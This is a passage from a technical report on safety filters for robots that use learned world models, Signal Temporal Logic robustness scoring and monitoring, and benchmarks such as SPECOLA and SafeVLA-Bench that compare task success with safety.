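Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy learn both from data. A network called a world model compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how those numbers will change under each action. People label images as safe or failed, and a second network learns the margin ℓ from the labels. Reinforcement learning then estimates V using the world model's predictions. In simulation, the resulting filter reduced failures by 63.6% compared with the unfiltered policy. Nakamura and colleagues note that the safety assurance depends on the training data, since the robot avoids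 failure only "in its representation of the world".

The learned margin is a classifier, and its training determines what its numbers mean. For a chosen constant δ, the penalty is

max(0, δ − ℓ) for a safe image, and max(0, δ + ℓ) for a failed one

The penalty is zero once ℓ exceeds δ on a safe image or is below −δ on a failed one. The sign of ℓ is trained to separate safe images from failed ones, but its size means almost nothing, because past these thresholds nothing in the training distinguishes a bag that is about to tip from one that lies flat.

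Suppose a perfect classifier gives the cart +1 when it is short of the wall and −1 when it touches the wall. V is then +1 in every state from which the cart can stop in time, and −1 otherwise. At 3 m from the wall, V is +1 whether the cart moves at 1 m/s and can stop with 2.75 m to spare or moves at 3.4 m/s and can stop with 11 cm to spare. A filter that switches to full braking at the last moment can use this value, but a barrier filter cannot, because all actions score the same until one of them makes a collision unavoidable. A tester also cannot use these values to rank two safe runs, because both score +1.

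### Smoothing a learned margin

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues set out to make such values usable for barrier filters, with a method they call LatentCBF. They begin with a theorem about slopes. Let L_ℓ and L_V be the Lipschitz constants of the margin and the discounted value, and let L_f be the corresponding constant for the dynamics, which limits how much further apart two states can be after one step under the same action. If γL_f is less than 1, then

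L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f) }

The proof compares the values of two nearby states. If the present margin determines the value, they differ by at most L_ℓ times the distance between the states. If the future determines it, the next states may be up to L_f times as far apart, so L_V ≤ (1 − γ)L_ℓ + γL_f L_V. Solving for L_V gives the second term.

The theorem shows that a smooth margin is enough for a smooth value, but not that it is necessary, because it gives only an upper limit on the value's slope. It also requires γL_f to be less than 1, which is a strict condition. For the cart with steps of 0.1 seconds, measured in metres and metres per second, L_f is about 1.05. With γ = 0.995, the figure in the researchers' robot experiments, γL_f is greater than 1 and the theorem does not apply. At 4 m/s, the cart's exact value has a slope of 2.2, compared with 1 for its margin. The researchers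 acknowledge that the assumptions may fail for a world model, and that contact between objects can make the bound weak. The theorem is best treated as a reason to try smoother margins, and whether they help has to be tested in experiments.

Their way of smoothing the margin comes from image generation. During training they take points on the straight line between a safe latent state and a failed one, and add the penalty

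(‖∇ℓ‖ − β)²

where ‖∇ℓ‖ is the slope of the margin at that point and β is a small target slope. A second term pushes safe states up and failed states down, and a third keeps the sign correct. The method needs no labels beyond safe and failed. In a simulated driving task, the largest change in the margin within one step fell from 1.2 to 0.17, and the margin separated safe from failed states about as well as before.

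The new margin is still not a distance in metres, because its slope is measured with respect to the latent state rather than physical space. The penalty applies only at sampled points, so it does not guarantee a limit on the slope elsewhere.

A second change was to train V on runs from both controllers, half from each. Reinforcement learning normally tries out the fallback controller's actions, so the network learns little about the actions the task controller will propose. In a test with a fixed unsafe lift, the version without this mixture spilled the bag in 20% of trials.

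On the real robot, they ran each method 60 times, 20 from each of three starting arrangements:

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled without lifting | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching at the last moment | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier filter, ordinary classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The increase from 38% to 80% is a gain in usefulness, since all three filters prevented every spill. The two barrier filters differ only in the gradient penalty, which is good evidence that the smoother margin caused the improvement. But the size of the gain depends heavily on the starting arrangement. Where the task controller always chose an unsafe grasp, safe lifts rose from 10% under the switching filter to 100%. Where its behaviour varied, they rose from 5% to 40%, and where it was already safe, they stayed at 100%.

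### Calibrating a learned margin and counting refusals

If a margin has no units, a tester can calibrate it against examples. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user supply an image of the situation to avoid. Its margin measures how much the current latent state differs from that image, so it falls gradually as the robot approaches the failure. The method sets the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to ensure that a comparable new failure triggers the alarm with at least a chosen probability.

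That probability applies to the margin, but the filter compares the threshold with the learned safety value, which has its own errors. Agrawal and colleagues assume that these errors are small, because calibrating the value directly would require knowing which states make failure unavoidable.

A calibrated filter can also meet its target by refusing nearly every action. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how much a filter must refuse because it relies on a latent state. The paper groups similar latent states and actions into cells and computes the overlap, the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If a filter makes one decision per cell and accepts no unsafe action in the data, it must refuse at least that share of the safe actions.

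They compared three designs in a simulated maze, where a ball has to avoid the walls and a block that only the camera shows. All three filters had the same target, to accept no more than 2% of unsafe actions:

| Where the safety labels enter | Overlap | Unsafe actions accepted | Accepted among those the block makes unsafe | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on an unchanged world model | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
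| Training of the world model itself | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate safety network beside the world model | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The first two filters refuse far fewer safe actions than would be expected from their overlap, because a trained classifier can make different decisions within a cell. The overlap also depends on the choice of cells, and the first design's figure drops to 84–86% with twice as many groups of latent states. The overlap is useful for comparing latent states at the same resolution, but much less useful for predicting refusals.

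All three filters came close to the 2% target overall, but the first accepted 15.3% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block (fourth column). Mootz and colleagues found the cause using 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The first filter distinguished none of the pairs because the world model had dropped the block from the latent state, although the block was visible in the images. The separate safety network distinguished 86% of the pairs.

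These differences also appeared when a planner steered the ball. Without a filter, the ball reached 72% of the reachable goals. The first two filters lowered this to 39% and 32%. With the third, the ball again reached 72%, and wall contacts fell from 37% of runs to 6%. The comparison covers one simulated environment and one world model, so the ranking of the filters may not hold elsewhere.

### Errors of the world model

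Sometimes a camera image lacks the information a safety filter needs. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and lift it before the wax overheated. The robot failed in 85% of 20 trials when its filter used only an ordinary camera. When the filter also used an infrared camera, the robot lifted the pan in time in all 20.

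In the second task, the robot poured from an opaque bottle that might or might not contain rice. The camera could show a spill that had already happened, but not whether the bottle was full. The camera-only model gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that then caused a spill. With a touch sensor added, this happened only once in 50 trials.

A simple classifier using the ordinary camera's view of the wax was right 87% of the time, but that figure understates the problem because most of the images were safe. When safe and failed images counted equally, its accuracy was 63%, compared with 98% for the infrared camera.

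A world model can also predict badly in situations missing from its training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show a simulated car driving into a forbidden region that the training data did not cover. The model predicted that the car would jump to a safe position, so the safety value was high. Their remedy is to train several networks to predict the next latent state and to measure how much they disagree, a number u. The margin becomes

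min{ ℓ, κ(ε − u) }

where ε is a calibrated limit and κ is a positive scale. A state counts as failed if it looks unsafe or if the disagreement exceeds the limit.

Huriot and colleagues adjust the filter during operation instead. After each step, their method compares the value predicted for the last action with a new estimate based on the next image. If the predictions have been too high, the filter requires a higher value before it lets the task controller act. Over a long run, predictions are too high by more than the current allowance on at most roughly a chosen share of steps. They call this a soft guarantee. It concerns agreement between learned values, which may all be wrong.

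Cao and Bansal (2026) found in *When World Models Lie* that both safeguards can miss a serious error. They trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks of Seo and colleagues kept making similar predictions until the car crashed. The error measure of Huriot and colleagues stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because the old and new estimates came from the same faulty model.

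Their own method compares the latent state the model predicted with the one inferred from the actual image. It uses recent errors between the two to set the radius of a region around the next prediction, and the filter takes the lowest safety value in that region. The error rose at once in the slippery zone, and the filter steered the car away in time.

They then tested four filters on a real robot arm, in 480 replays of a task in which the arm tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the model received delayed images, their filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the next best. In a simulated arm task with similar disruptions, the more cautious method of Seo and colleagues had the fewest failures, but it often stalled before finishing.

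The statistical guarantee behind the new filter is weak at the settings used on the real robot. It allows the prediction error to exceed the radius on 45% of steps, plus an amount that shrinks as the run gets longer, and it holds with a probability of only 75%. It also requires the new runs to resemble the calibration runs, which they may not once the filter starts to intervene. The method can react only to errors that have already appeared in the images, so it would not prevent a first mistake that leads straight to a failure.

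## Writing a requirement in Signal Temporal Logic and computing its robustness

A margin function gives one number for each moment of a run, so it cannot check a deadline by itself. Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a formal language for timed rules, includes a way to score a whole run. This score, called robustness, is positive if the run meets the rule and negative if the run breaks it.

Maler and Ničković introduced STL in 2004. Older logics could express deadlines, but only for signals that are either true or false at each moment. STL added conditions on measured quantities such as distance, though the result for a run was still yes or no. Fainekos and Pappas (2009) developed numerical scores for a related language, Metric Temporal Logic. Donzé and Maler restated those scores for STL in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010).

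### Predicates, operators and time windows

A formula is built from predicates, which are conditions of the form f(x) ≥ 0, where f turns the state x into a number. If d is the cart's distance to the wall in metres, "at least 0.4 m away" becomes d − 0.4 ≥ 0.

The words "not", "and", "or" and "implies" combine predicates into larger formulas. Three more operators deal with time:

- G[a,b] φ ("always") means that φ holds at every moment from a to b seconds from now.
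- F[a,b] φ ("eventually") means that φ holds at some moment from a to b seconds from now.
- φ U[a,b] ψ ("until") means that ψ holds at some moment from a to b seconds from now, and that φ holds up to that moment.

For a complete formula, "now" is the start of the run. Inside another time operator, "now" is whichever moment the outer operator is checking. Lindemann, Matni and Pappas (2022), in *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes*, give an example in which a hospital robot has to visit region A and then region B, while it stays out of regions C and D where people may be:

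G[0,3](not C and not D) and F[1,2](A and F[0,1] B)

The robot must be in A at some moment between times 1 and 2. The window for reaching B starts when the robot is in A, so a robot in A at time 2 has until time 3 to reach B. Lindemann and colleagues scored six paths. One cut through D and scored −0.15, one narrowly avoided D and scored 0.01, and the other four scored 0.25.

### The robustness rules

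Each operator has a rule for computing a formula's robustness from the robustness of its parts. We write ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of formula φ at time t.

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | f(x(t)) |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ implies ψ | the larger of −ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
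| F[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | the largest value, for t′ from t+a to t+b, of min{ρ(ψ, t′), smallest ρ(φ, t″) for t ≤ t″ < t′} |

"Always" takes the minimum because one bad moment is enough to break the requirement, while "eventually" takes the maximum because one good moment is enough to meet it. The rule for "implies" follows from the rules for "not" and "or", since "if φ then ψ" means "not φ, or ψ". A robustness of exactly zero is a borderline case that papers treat differently.

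Software first computes the robustness of every predicate at every reading, then of the smallest subformulas, then of larger ones, up to the whole formula.

The until rule is the hardest to read. Suppose the wall is a sliding gate, and the cart must stay at least 1 m away until the gate is at least 0.8 m open. At the six readings, the gate is open by 0, 0, 0.5, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.2 m. At 3 seconds, the gate is open 0.4 m more than required, and before then the cart had stayed at least 0.6 m beyond its 1 m limit. The robustness is the smaller of these two margins, 0.4, because no other moment gives a higher value.

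At 3 seconds, though, the cart is only 0.8 m from the gate. The rule in the table, which Donzé and Maler use, ignores the distance at the moment the gate opens. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) includes that moment, which gives the same run a score of −0.2. With one reading a second, the run passes under the first rule and fails under the second. A tester who uses "until" should check which version the software implements.

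The distance score from earlier in the report is a special case. Take signed distance to the forbidden set as the only predicate, and require it to be at least zero throughout the run:

ρ(G[0,T](sd(x) ≥ 0), 0) = min over t of sd(x(t))

This is the smallest signed distance, 0.5 m for the cart. Any other margin function can replace sd, including one that subtracts the stopping distance.

### Two rules for the cart

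The cart's distances at 0 to 5 seconds were 5.0, 3.0, 1.6, 0.8, 0.5 and 1.2 m. Take a clearance rule that the cart must always stay at least 0.4 m from the wall:

G[0,5](d ≥ 0.4)

The smallest reading is 0.5 m, so the robustness is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1.

A recovery rule involves a deadline. During the first 3 seconds, whenever the cart is closer than 1 m, it must be back to at least 0.9 m within 2 seconds:

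G[0,3]((d < 1) implies F[0,2](d ≥ 0.9))

The robustness of "not closer than 1 m" is d − 1. The robustness of "back to at least 0.9 m within 2 seconds" is the largest distance in the current and next two readings, minus 0.9. At each moment, the implication takes the larger of these:

| Time (s) | Distance (m) | d − 1 | Largest distance within 2 s, minus 0.9 | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
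| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

"Always" takes the smallest of the four values, so the robustness is 0.3. It comes from the last reading, 1.2 m, which is 0.3 m more than the rule requires.

If the cart has to meet both rules, the robustness is the smaller of 0.1 and 0.3, which is 0.1. This value comes from the clearance rule, which the run came closest to breaking.

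### How long a run must be

Checking the recovery rule at every moment up to 3 seconds requires readings from up to 2 seconds later, so the recording has to last at least 5 seconds. In general, a predicate needs only the current reading. "Not" adds no time, while "and", "or" and "implies" need the longer of the recordings their two parts need. Each G[a,b] or F[a,b] adds b to the length its contents need, and "until" adds b to the longer of the lengths its two parts need.

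If a recording is too short, the definitions of Fainekos and Pappas cut the window off at the last reading, and some software does the same without warning. If the cart's recording stopped at 4 seconds, the recovery rule would score −0.1 instead of 0.3, a false violation, because the cart had not yet backed away. The score can also be too high. If the recording stopped at 2 seconds, the clearance rule would score 1.2 instead of 0.1.

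If a window contains no readings, "always" has a robustness of plus infinity and "eventually" minus infinity, by the usual mathematical convention. An infinite score in a results file is therefore a good sign that a run ended too early. The tester can avoid these errors by computing the required run length first and setting aside shorter runs, except those that ended early because of a crash, since excluding them would hide the failures.

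### From a sentence to a formula

Some phrases translate almost directly. Fushimi and colleagues map "reach X" to "eventually X", "avoid X" to "always not X", and "within T seconds" to the window [0,T]. It is often harder to tell how the phrases fit together. In their example, "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A", avoiding A may apply only to the trip to C or to both trips. A robot that reaches B by driving through A breaks the rule only under the second reading. Their software keeps a formula for each reading and ranks them by how plausible they are under the grammar. They suggest showing the user a path for each formula to make the difference easier to see.

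A rule can also leave out something its author took for granted. The cart's recovery rule requires only one reading of at least 0.9 m, so a cart that backs away and immediately returns still passes. In an example from Maler and Ničković, a signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units of a trigger and then stay there for at least 300. Writing this requires an "always" inside an "eventually". The cart's rule would similarly end with F[0,2] G[0,1](d ≥ 0.9), and the recording would then have to last 6 seconds.

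People often miss such problems when they read a formula. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people formulas that constrained a team's moves in a game of capture the flag. Participants had to say whether every plan that met the formula would win the game, and if not, whether the formula allowed a loss or ruled out every plan. They were right 45% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing among the three answers. Rewriting the formulas as English text or decision trees made no significant difference, and people were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

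This task is harder than reading a formula because it involves thinking through every plan the formula allows, so the 45% doesn't mean that people misread half of all formulas. Participants tended to approve formulas, so they did well on valid ones and badly on those that allowed a loss. This pattern is more worrying than the 45% itself, because a reviewer with the same tendency would let a faulty safety rule through.

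A better check is to score the formula on a few short, invented runs whose correct results are obvious. For example, a cart that stops 0.8 m from the wall and stays there should break the recovery rule, and the formula correctly gives it a negative score, −0.1.

### Common mistakes

**A wrong time window can change the score.** If the tester shortens the deadline in the recovery rule from 2 seconds to 1, the cart's score drops from 0.3 to −0.1. Some tools count windows in readings instead of seconds, so at ten readings a second, a deadline of 2 is only 0.2 seconds. Nested windows can also last longer than they appear to. *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) notes that an outer window limits only the time of its own goal. In the hospital formula, the outer window ends at time 2, but the robot may reach B as late as time 3.

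Without the "always" operator, G[0,3], at the front, the recovery rule applies only to the first moment of the run. The cart then scores 4.1 whatever it does after the first 2 seconds. Siu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which students and researchers familiar with a similar logic dropped "always" or "eventually", or added one by accident.

A cart can score well on a conditional rule because the condition never arises. A cart parked 5 m from the wall also scores 4.1 on the recovery rule, because it never comes closer than 1 m and never has to recover. The cart that did recover scored only 0.3. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging* addresses this problem, called vacuity.

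*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives the example of a rule about what must happen after a car's speed exceeds 100. Any run in which the car never exceeds that speed passes automatically. The remedy is to score a second formula, stating that the condition never occurs, and to flag every run that satisfies it. A tester should also report how many runs triggered the condition, because a thousand passes are little evidence of safety if only three of the carts came near the wall.

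A yes/no signal, such as a bumper switch, might record +1 for no contact and −1 for contact. The rule "always no contact" then scores +1 for every safe run. Combining this rule with others can also give a misleading score. If the cart stays 5 m away, the clearance rule scores 4.6, but "clearance and no contact" scores 1, which is the number the programmer chose for the switch. Where possible, the predicate should use the distance or force that triggers the switch.

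### Monitoring during and after a run

The simplest way to score a run is to record all of it and apply the rules afterwards. Scoring during the run is useful when a simulation takes hours, or when the machine has to react to a violation, but it is harder because a rule may depend on readings that don't exist yet.

Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, solve this by computing a range instead of a single number. The range runs from the lowest to the highest robustness the finished run could have. Suppose the cart's sensor can read anything from 0 to 10 m. After each reading, the ranges are:

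| Time (s) | Clearance rule | Recovery rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 to 4.6 | −0.9 to 9.1 |
| 1 | −0.4 to 2.6 | −0.9 to 9.1 |
| 2 | −0.4 to 1.2 | −0.9 to 4.1 |
| 3 | −0.4 to 0.4 | −0.1 to 2.1 |
| 4 | −0.4 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If the top of the range falls below zero, the run is certain to break the rule and the tester can stop it. If the bottom rises above zero, the run is certain to pass. At 4 seconds the cart could still pass or fail, so using the range avoids the false violation that a cut-off window would produce.

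In most of their experiments, which included large car models from industry, stopping early saved 10–20% of the simulation time. The monitoring itself added less than 1%, partly because it uses an efficient method to find the maximum in a moving window. The method discards every reading that can no longer be the largest in any later window.

We can also write rules that only look backwards. The recovery rule becomes: if the cart was closer than 1 m two seconds ago, it has been at least 0.9 m away at some moment since then. This rule gives the same four values as before, each two seconds later. The monitor doesn't need to predict future states, but it reports a missed deadline only after the deadline has passed.

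A monitor can also help a robot correct itself. In Torshizi and colleagues' system, a vision-language model writes the STL formula from an instruction, and a conventional controller carries out the task. When the robot breaks a rule, the monitor tells the model which rule was broken, when and by what margin, and the model replans. On 49 simulated tasks with added constraints, the system finished safely 80% of the time, compared with 14% for SmolVLA, a learned policy. The two differ in many other ways, so this comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the monitor.

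### SPECOLA and the evaluation of robot policies

Scoring a formula in a simulator requires connecting its predicates to the simulator's internal data. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) presents a tool that does much of this work. The tool supports nine simulators and benchmarks, and users can add others by writing an adapter.

SPECOLA first lists the objects in the scene and the signals available for each, with units where known. The user then writes formulas over these signals. Next, the tool checks that every name in the formulas matches something in the scene, which catches misspelled signals before a long test. Finally, it computes robustness at every step while the policy runs, using rules that depend only on the signals up to that step. It can also replay recorded demonstrations.

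In one example task, a robot arm puts a bowl in a drawer and closes it. The user might require the drawer to be closed, every contact force on the robot to stay below 140 newtons, and the wrist's torque commands to stay within 12 newton-metres over the last second. The user writes the force rule once, and SPECOLA creates a separate monitor for each pair of touching bodies.

Mensah and Kress-Gazit ran 36 tasks with and without monitoring, and the robot's actions and the outcomes were identical. With monitoring, the control loop took 17.6% longer on average, mostly because of reading the simulator's state. Evaluating the formulas took only about half a millisecond per step.

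They then used the tool to re-examine the success rates of several robot policies. For each task, they wrote the benchmark's definition of success as a formula and looked at its robustness.

**False failures.** In one task, the robot has to put a chocolate pudding in a basket. The policy VLA-Adapter succeeded in 46 of 50 runs, and OpenVLA succeeded in 26. VLA-Adapter's narrowest success passed by 0.056 mm, and OpenVLA's narrowest failure missed by 14.9 mm. In both runs the pudding ended up slightly inside the basket, and the two final positions were less than the pudding's width apart. Another OpenVLA failure, which counts the same as the narrow one in the success rate, scored −448.5 mm because the robot had put a juice carton in the basket instead.

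In a task with two mugs and two plates, VLA-Adapter succeeded in all 50 runs and a policy called π0.5 in 45. The benchmark requires each mug's centre to be less than 30 mm from the centre of its plate. The five failed runs exceeded this limit by less than 4 mm, and both mugs were resting on their plates in each one. If these runs counted as successes, both policies would have succeeded in all 50.

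This is a good reason to look at runs near the threshold, but not to relabel only the failures. A tester who changes the threshold should apply the new one to every policy and also inspect the runs that passed by the smallest margins.

A third benchmark task involves stacking three bowls and returning both arms to their starting positions. π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 25 runs, and the benchmark gave all six failures the same partial score. Mensah and Kress-Gazit scored each part of the goal separately. In one failure, the bowls were properly stacked but the arms had not returned. In another, the arms had returned but the bowls had tipped over. The other four runs failed both parts. These problems need different fixes, but the benchmark's score does not distinguish them.

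**Unstable successes.** The benchmark ends a run as soon as the goal holds. Mensah and Kress-Gazit let the OpenVLA-OFT policy continue for one more second in 47 successful runs of the two-mug task. The goal held throughout that second in only 16 of them. In one run, the mug touched the plate while the gripper still held it, and the robot then lifted it again by 26.5 mm. Some of the other 31 runs might have ended well given more time, but the benchmark clearly counted some runs as successes too early.

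**Contact force.** In another task, the robot turns on a stove and puts a pot on it. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 49 of 50 runs and π0.5 in all 50. Almost all of these runs broke the 140-newton rule while a finger pressed the stove's button. Mensah and Kress-Gazit therefore wrote a second rule, which allows forces above 140 newtons for up to half a second but never allows 280 newtons or more:

| Policy | Successful runs | Broke the 140 N rule | Broke the rule with a time allowance |
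|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 49 | 42 (86%) | 15 (31%) |
| π0.5 | 50 | 47 (94%) | 12 (24%) |

The new rule separates brief taps from long presses and reverses the ranking of the two policies. Neither difference is large for 50 runs. Since the researchers wrote the new rule after seeing how the first one behaved, a fair comparison would need new runs.

### SafeVLA-Bench and the gap between success and safety

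SafeVLA-Bench, the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, applies STL rules to many tasks at once. It covers 58 tabletop and kitchen tasks and 24 policies, and uses these limits:

| What the rule limits | Limit |
|---|---|
| Contact force (arm on furniture, held object on furniture, or any contact) | 200 N |
| Movement of an object that is not part of the task | 5 mm |
| Tilt of a carried object | 15° |
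| Downward slip of a held object | 2 cm |
| Joint torque | 87 N·m |
| Contact between parts of the robot's own arm | None allowed |

Each rule has the form "always within the limit", and a run is safe if it meets every rule that applies to its task. For example, the tilt rule does not apply to putting a bottle in a wine rack, because that task requires tilting the bottle. The exemption covers the whole run, so the benchmark would miss a dangerous tilt earlier in the task. Rules with narrower time windows could avoid this but would take more work for each task.

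To put rules with different units on one scale, Fan and colleagues divide the size of each violation by a fixed reference amount and cap the resulting severity at 1. For contact force, the limit and the reference amount are both 200 newtons, so a force of 201 newtons has a severity of 0.005, 300 newtons a severity of 0.5, and 400 newtons or more a severity of 1. Contact between parts of the arm is a yes/no signal, so any such contact has a severity of 1. The run's severity is the highest of these values.

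The gap between success and safety was wider in the kitchen than on the tabletop tasks. Depending on the policy, 38–56% of successful kitchen runs were unsafe. Among five policies tested from the same starting conditions, the success rate ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of safe runs stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate of the nine kitchen policies but ranked sixth for safety.

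These percentages depend heavily on the limits. Fan and colleagues base their 200-newton limit on the same safety standard that Mensah and Kress-Gazit cite for 140 newtons, so citing a standard does not determine the limit. Fan and colleagues also rescored their runs with six moderate changes to the limits and compared the new rankings of the policies with the original. The rankings were fairly stable, with an average agreement of 0.84 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They were less stable when the force limit changed, which is the limit that matters most near people. Halving it lowered the agreement for the safety ranking to 0.55.

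On four of the 58 tasks, even the policy with the lowest rate broke a rule in more than half of its successes. One of these tasks is turning on a microwave, where the robot has to press something, as in the stove example. Either the policies all press too hard or the rule is too strict for the task, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

On the tabletop tasks, the longest stretch above a force limit typically lasted a single control step, and in the kitchen it lasted four steps, at most 200 milliseconds. A rule with a half-second allowance, like the one for the stove, would probably permit many of these violations. Objects that the robot displaced usually stayed displaced, so a time allowance would make little difference to the rule about them. The brief force peaks are also the least reliable measurements, because the simulator computes contact only once per step and smooths out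 short impacts.

The scores can also be useful for training. Fan and colleagues collected 607 pairs of successful runs by π0.5 from the same starting states, one safe and one unsafe in each pair, and trained the policy to prefer the safe ones. Averaged over three training attempts, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The test used new starting states but the same rules, so the gain may not extend to hazards the rules leave out.

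Almost all of this evidence comes from simulation. In a small trial on a real robot arm, Fan and colleagues used video to check runs against two of the eight types of rule, and found that 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

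## What a robustness value does and does not mean

The cart scored 0.1 on its clearance rule and 0.3 on its recovery rule. Both scores are positive, so it met both rules. The sizes of the scores are harder to interpret, and a controller that usually scores 0.3 may not be safer than one that usually scores 0.1.

### Two guarantees

A run meets the formula if its robustness is positive and breaks it if its robustness is negative. A robustness of zero is inconclusive. For example, a cart whose closest distance to the wall is exactly 0.4 m meets the rule d ≥ 0.4 and breaks the rule d > 0.4, but it scores zero on both. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2025) counts zero as a violation because the smallest disturbance could make the run break the formula.

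The other guarantee concerns the size of the score. Take the distance between two runs to be the largest gap between their states at any one moment. Let D be the distance from the tested run to the nearest run with the opposite verdict. Fainekos and Pappas proved that if every predicate is a signed distance, then

|ρ| ≤ D

For the cart, this means that any run that always stays less than 0.1 m from the recorded one also meets the clearance rule.

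The proof extends the earlier argument about signed distance. If two runs never differ by more than Δ, their signed distances don't either. Changing a sign or taking a minimum or maximum cannot widen that difference, so the final scores also differ by at most Δ. If one run passes with a score of ρ and another fails, the failing run scores zero or less, so the scores differ by at least ρ and the runs must be at least ρ apart. For predicates that are not distances, the tester first has to divide by the Lipschitz constant, as with any other margin function. The corrections for gaps between readings also apply.

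### How far the score can fall short

Lindemann and colleagues point out that D is generally hard to calculate because it depends on the set of all runs that satisfy the formula. Robustness is an easily computed substitute that never exceeds D but can be much smaller.

The shortfall can be infinite. No run can violate the formula "x is at least 0, or x is below 0", so D is infinite. The formula's robustness is the larger of x and −x, which is 3 at x = 3 and zero at x = 0. This happens because the rules score each half separately, without accounting for the fact that the two halves cover every case.

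Testers often write rules in a way that lowers the robustness value without changing which positions are permitted. Suppose a road has two lanes, each 3.5 m wide, and the rule is "always in the left lane or in the right lane". A car that moves from the middle of one lane to the middle of the other crosses the line between them, where its margin in each lane is zero. The run therefore scores zero, as if it were on the verge of a violation. If the tester instead writes the rule as "always between the edges of the road", which permits exactly the same positions, the same run scores 1.75 m.

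A low positive score is a reason to inspect the run, but it is not yet evidence of a near miss, because the score can also drop at a boundary inside the safe region, such as the line between two permitted lanes. Scores from two formulas are comparable only if the tester has checked that neither formula produces low scores at such a boundary.

### Mixed units

The minimum and maximum compare margins as plain numbers, regardless of units, so changing a unit can change which rule determines the score, as it did with the robot arm's distance and force margins. It doesn't change whether the behavior satisfies the rules, because each margin keeps its sign.

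Peltomäki and Porres show how this can mislead, using a rule that requires either the speed to stay below 50 for the first 10 seconds or the engine to exceed 2,700 revolutions per minute (rpm) at some point in the first 30. In their example, the speed never exceeds 5 and the engine never exceeds 1,000 rpm. The two conditions score 45 and −1,700, and "or" takes the larger score, 45. Scores could be put on a scale up to 1 by dividing them by the largest margin that either condition allows. The engine can reach 4,800 rpm, so that margin is 2,100. The scaled score is then 45/2,100, or about 0.02, which makes the run look close to a violation although the car is barely moving.

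The proposed repair is to divide the score by the largest possible margin for the condition that decided it. For speed that margin is 50, which gives a more sensible 45/50 = 0.9. The result still depends on the signal ranges the tester assumes. If the speed signal can also fall to −10 when the car reverses, the same run scores 45/60 = 0.75. Scaling can also reverse the order of two runs. A run that meets the speed condition by 10 scores 0.2, while one that meets only the engine condition, by 300 rpm, scores 0.14, even though its raw score is much higher (300 against 10).

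Their method still uses the raw numbers to choose the deciding condition, so the score can depend on the units. Suppose the car again never exceeds a speed of 5, but the engine briefly reaches 2,800 rpm. The raw margins are 45 for speed and 100 for the engine, so the engine condition determines the scaled score, which is 100/2,100, or 0.05. If the engine is instead measured in thousands of revolutions per minute, its margin is 0.1, so the speed condition determines the score, which is 0.9.

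It is safer to scale every predicate before taking any minimum or maximum. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for a more expressive logic related to STL, using known operating bounds. It notes that without scaling, a score that mixes units has no direct physical meaning.

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, call it essential to scale each margin by the range of its variable. Their example is a robot that must be past position 5 on a 10-unit track with more than 30% battery. At position 6, the unscaled score is 1 whether the battery is at 31% or 100%. With scaling, the position margin is 0.1 and the margin for a battery at 31% is 0.01, so the battery sets the score. The scaled score is a proportion, no longer a distance, and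 the chosen ranges determine how much battery charge counts as much as one unit of track.

### One moment and one rule decide the score

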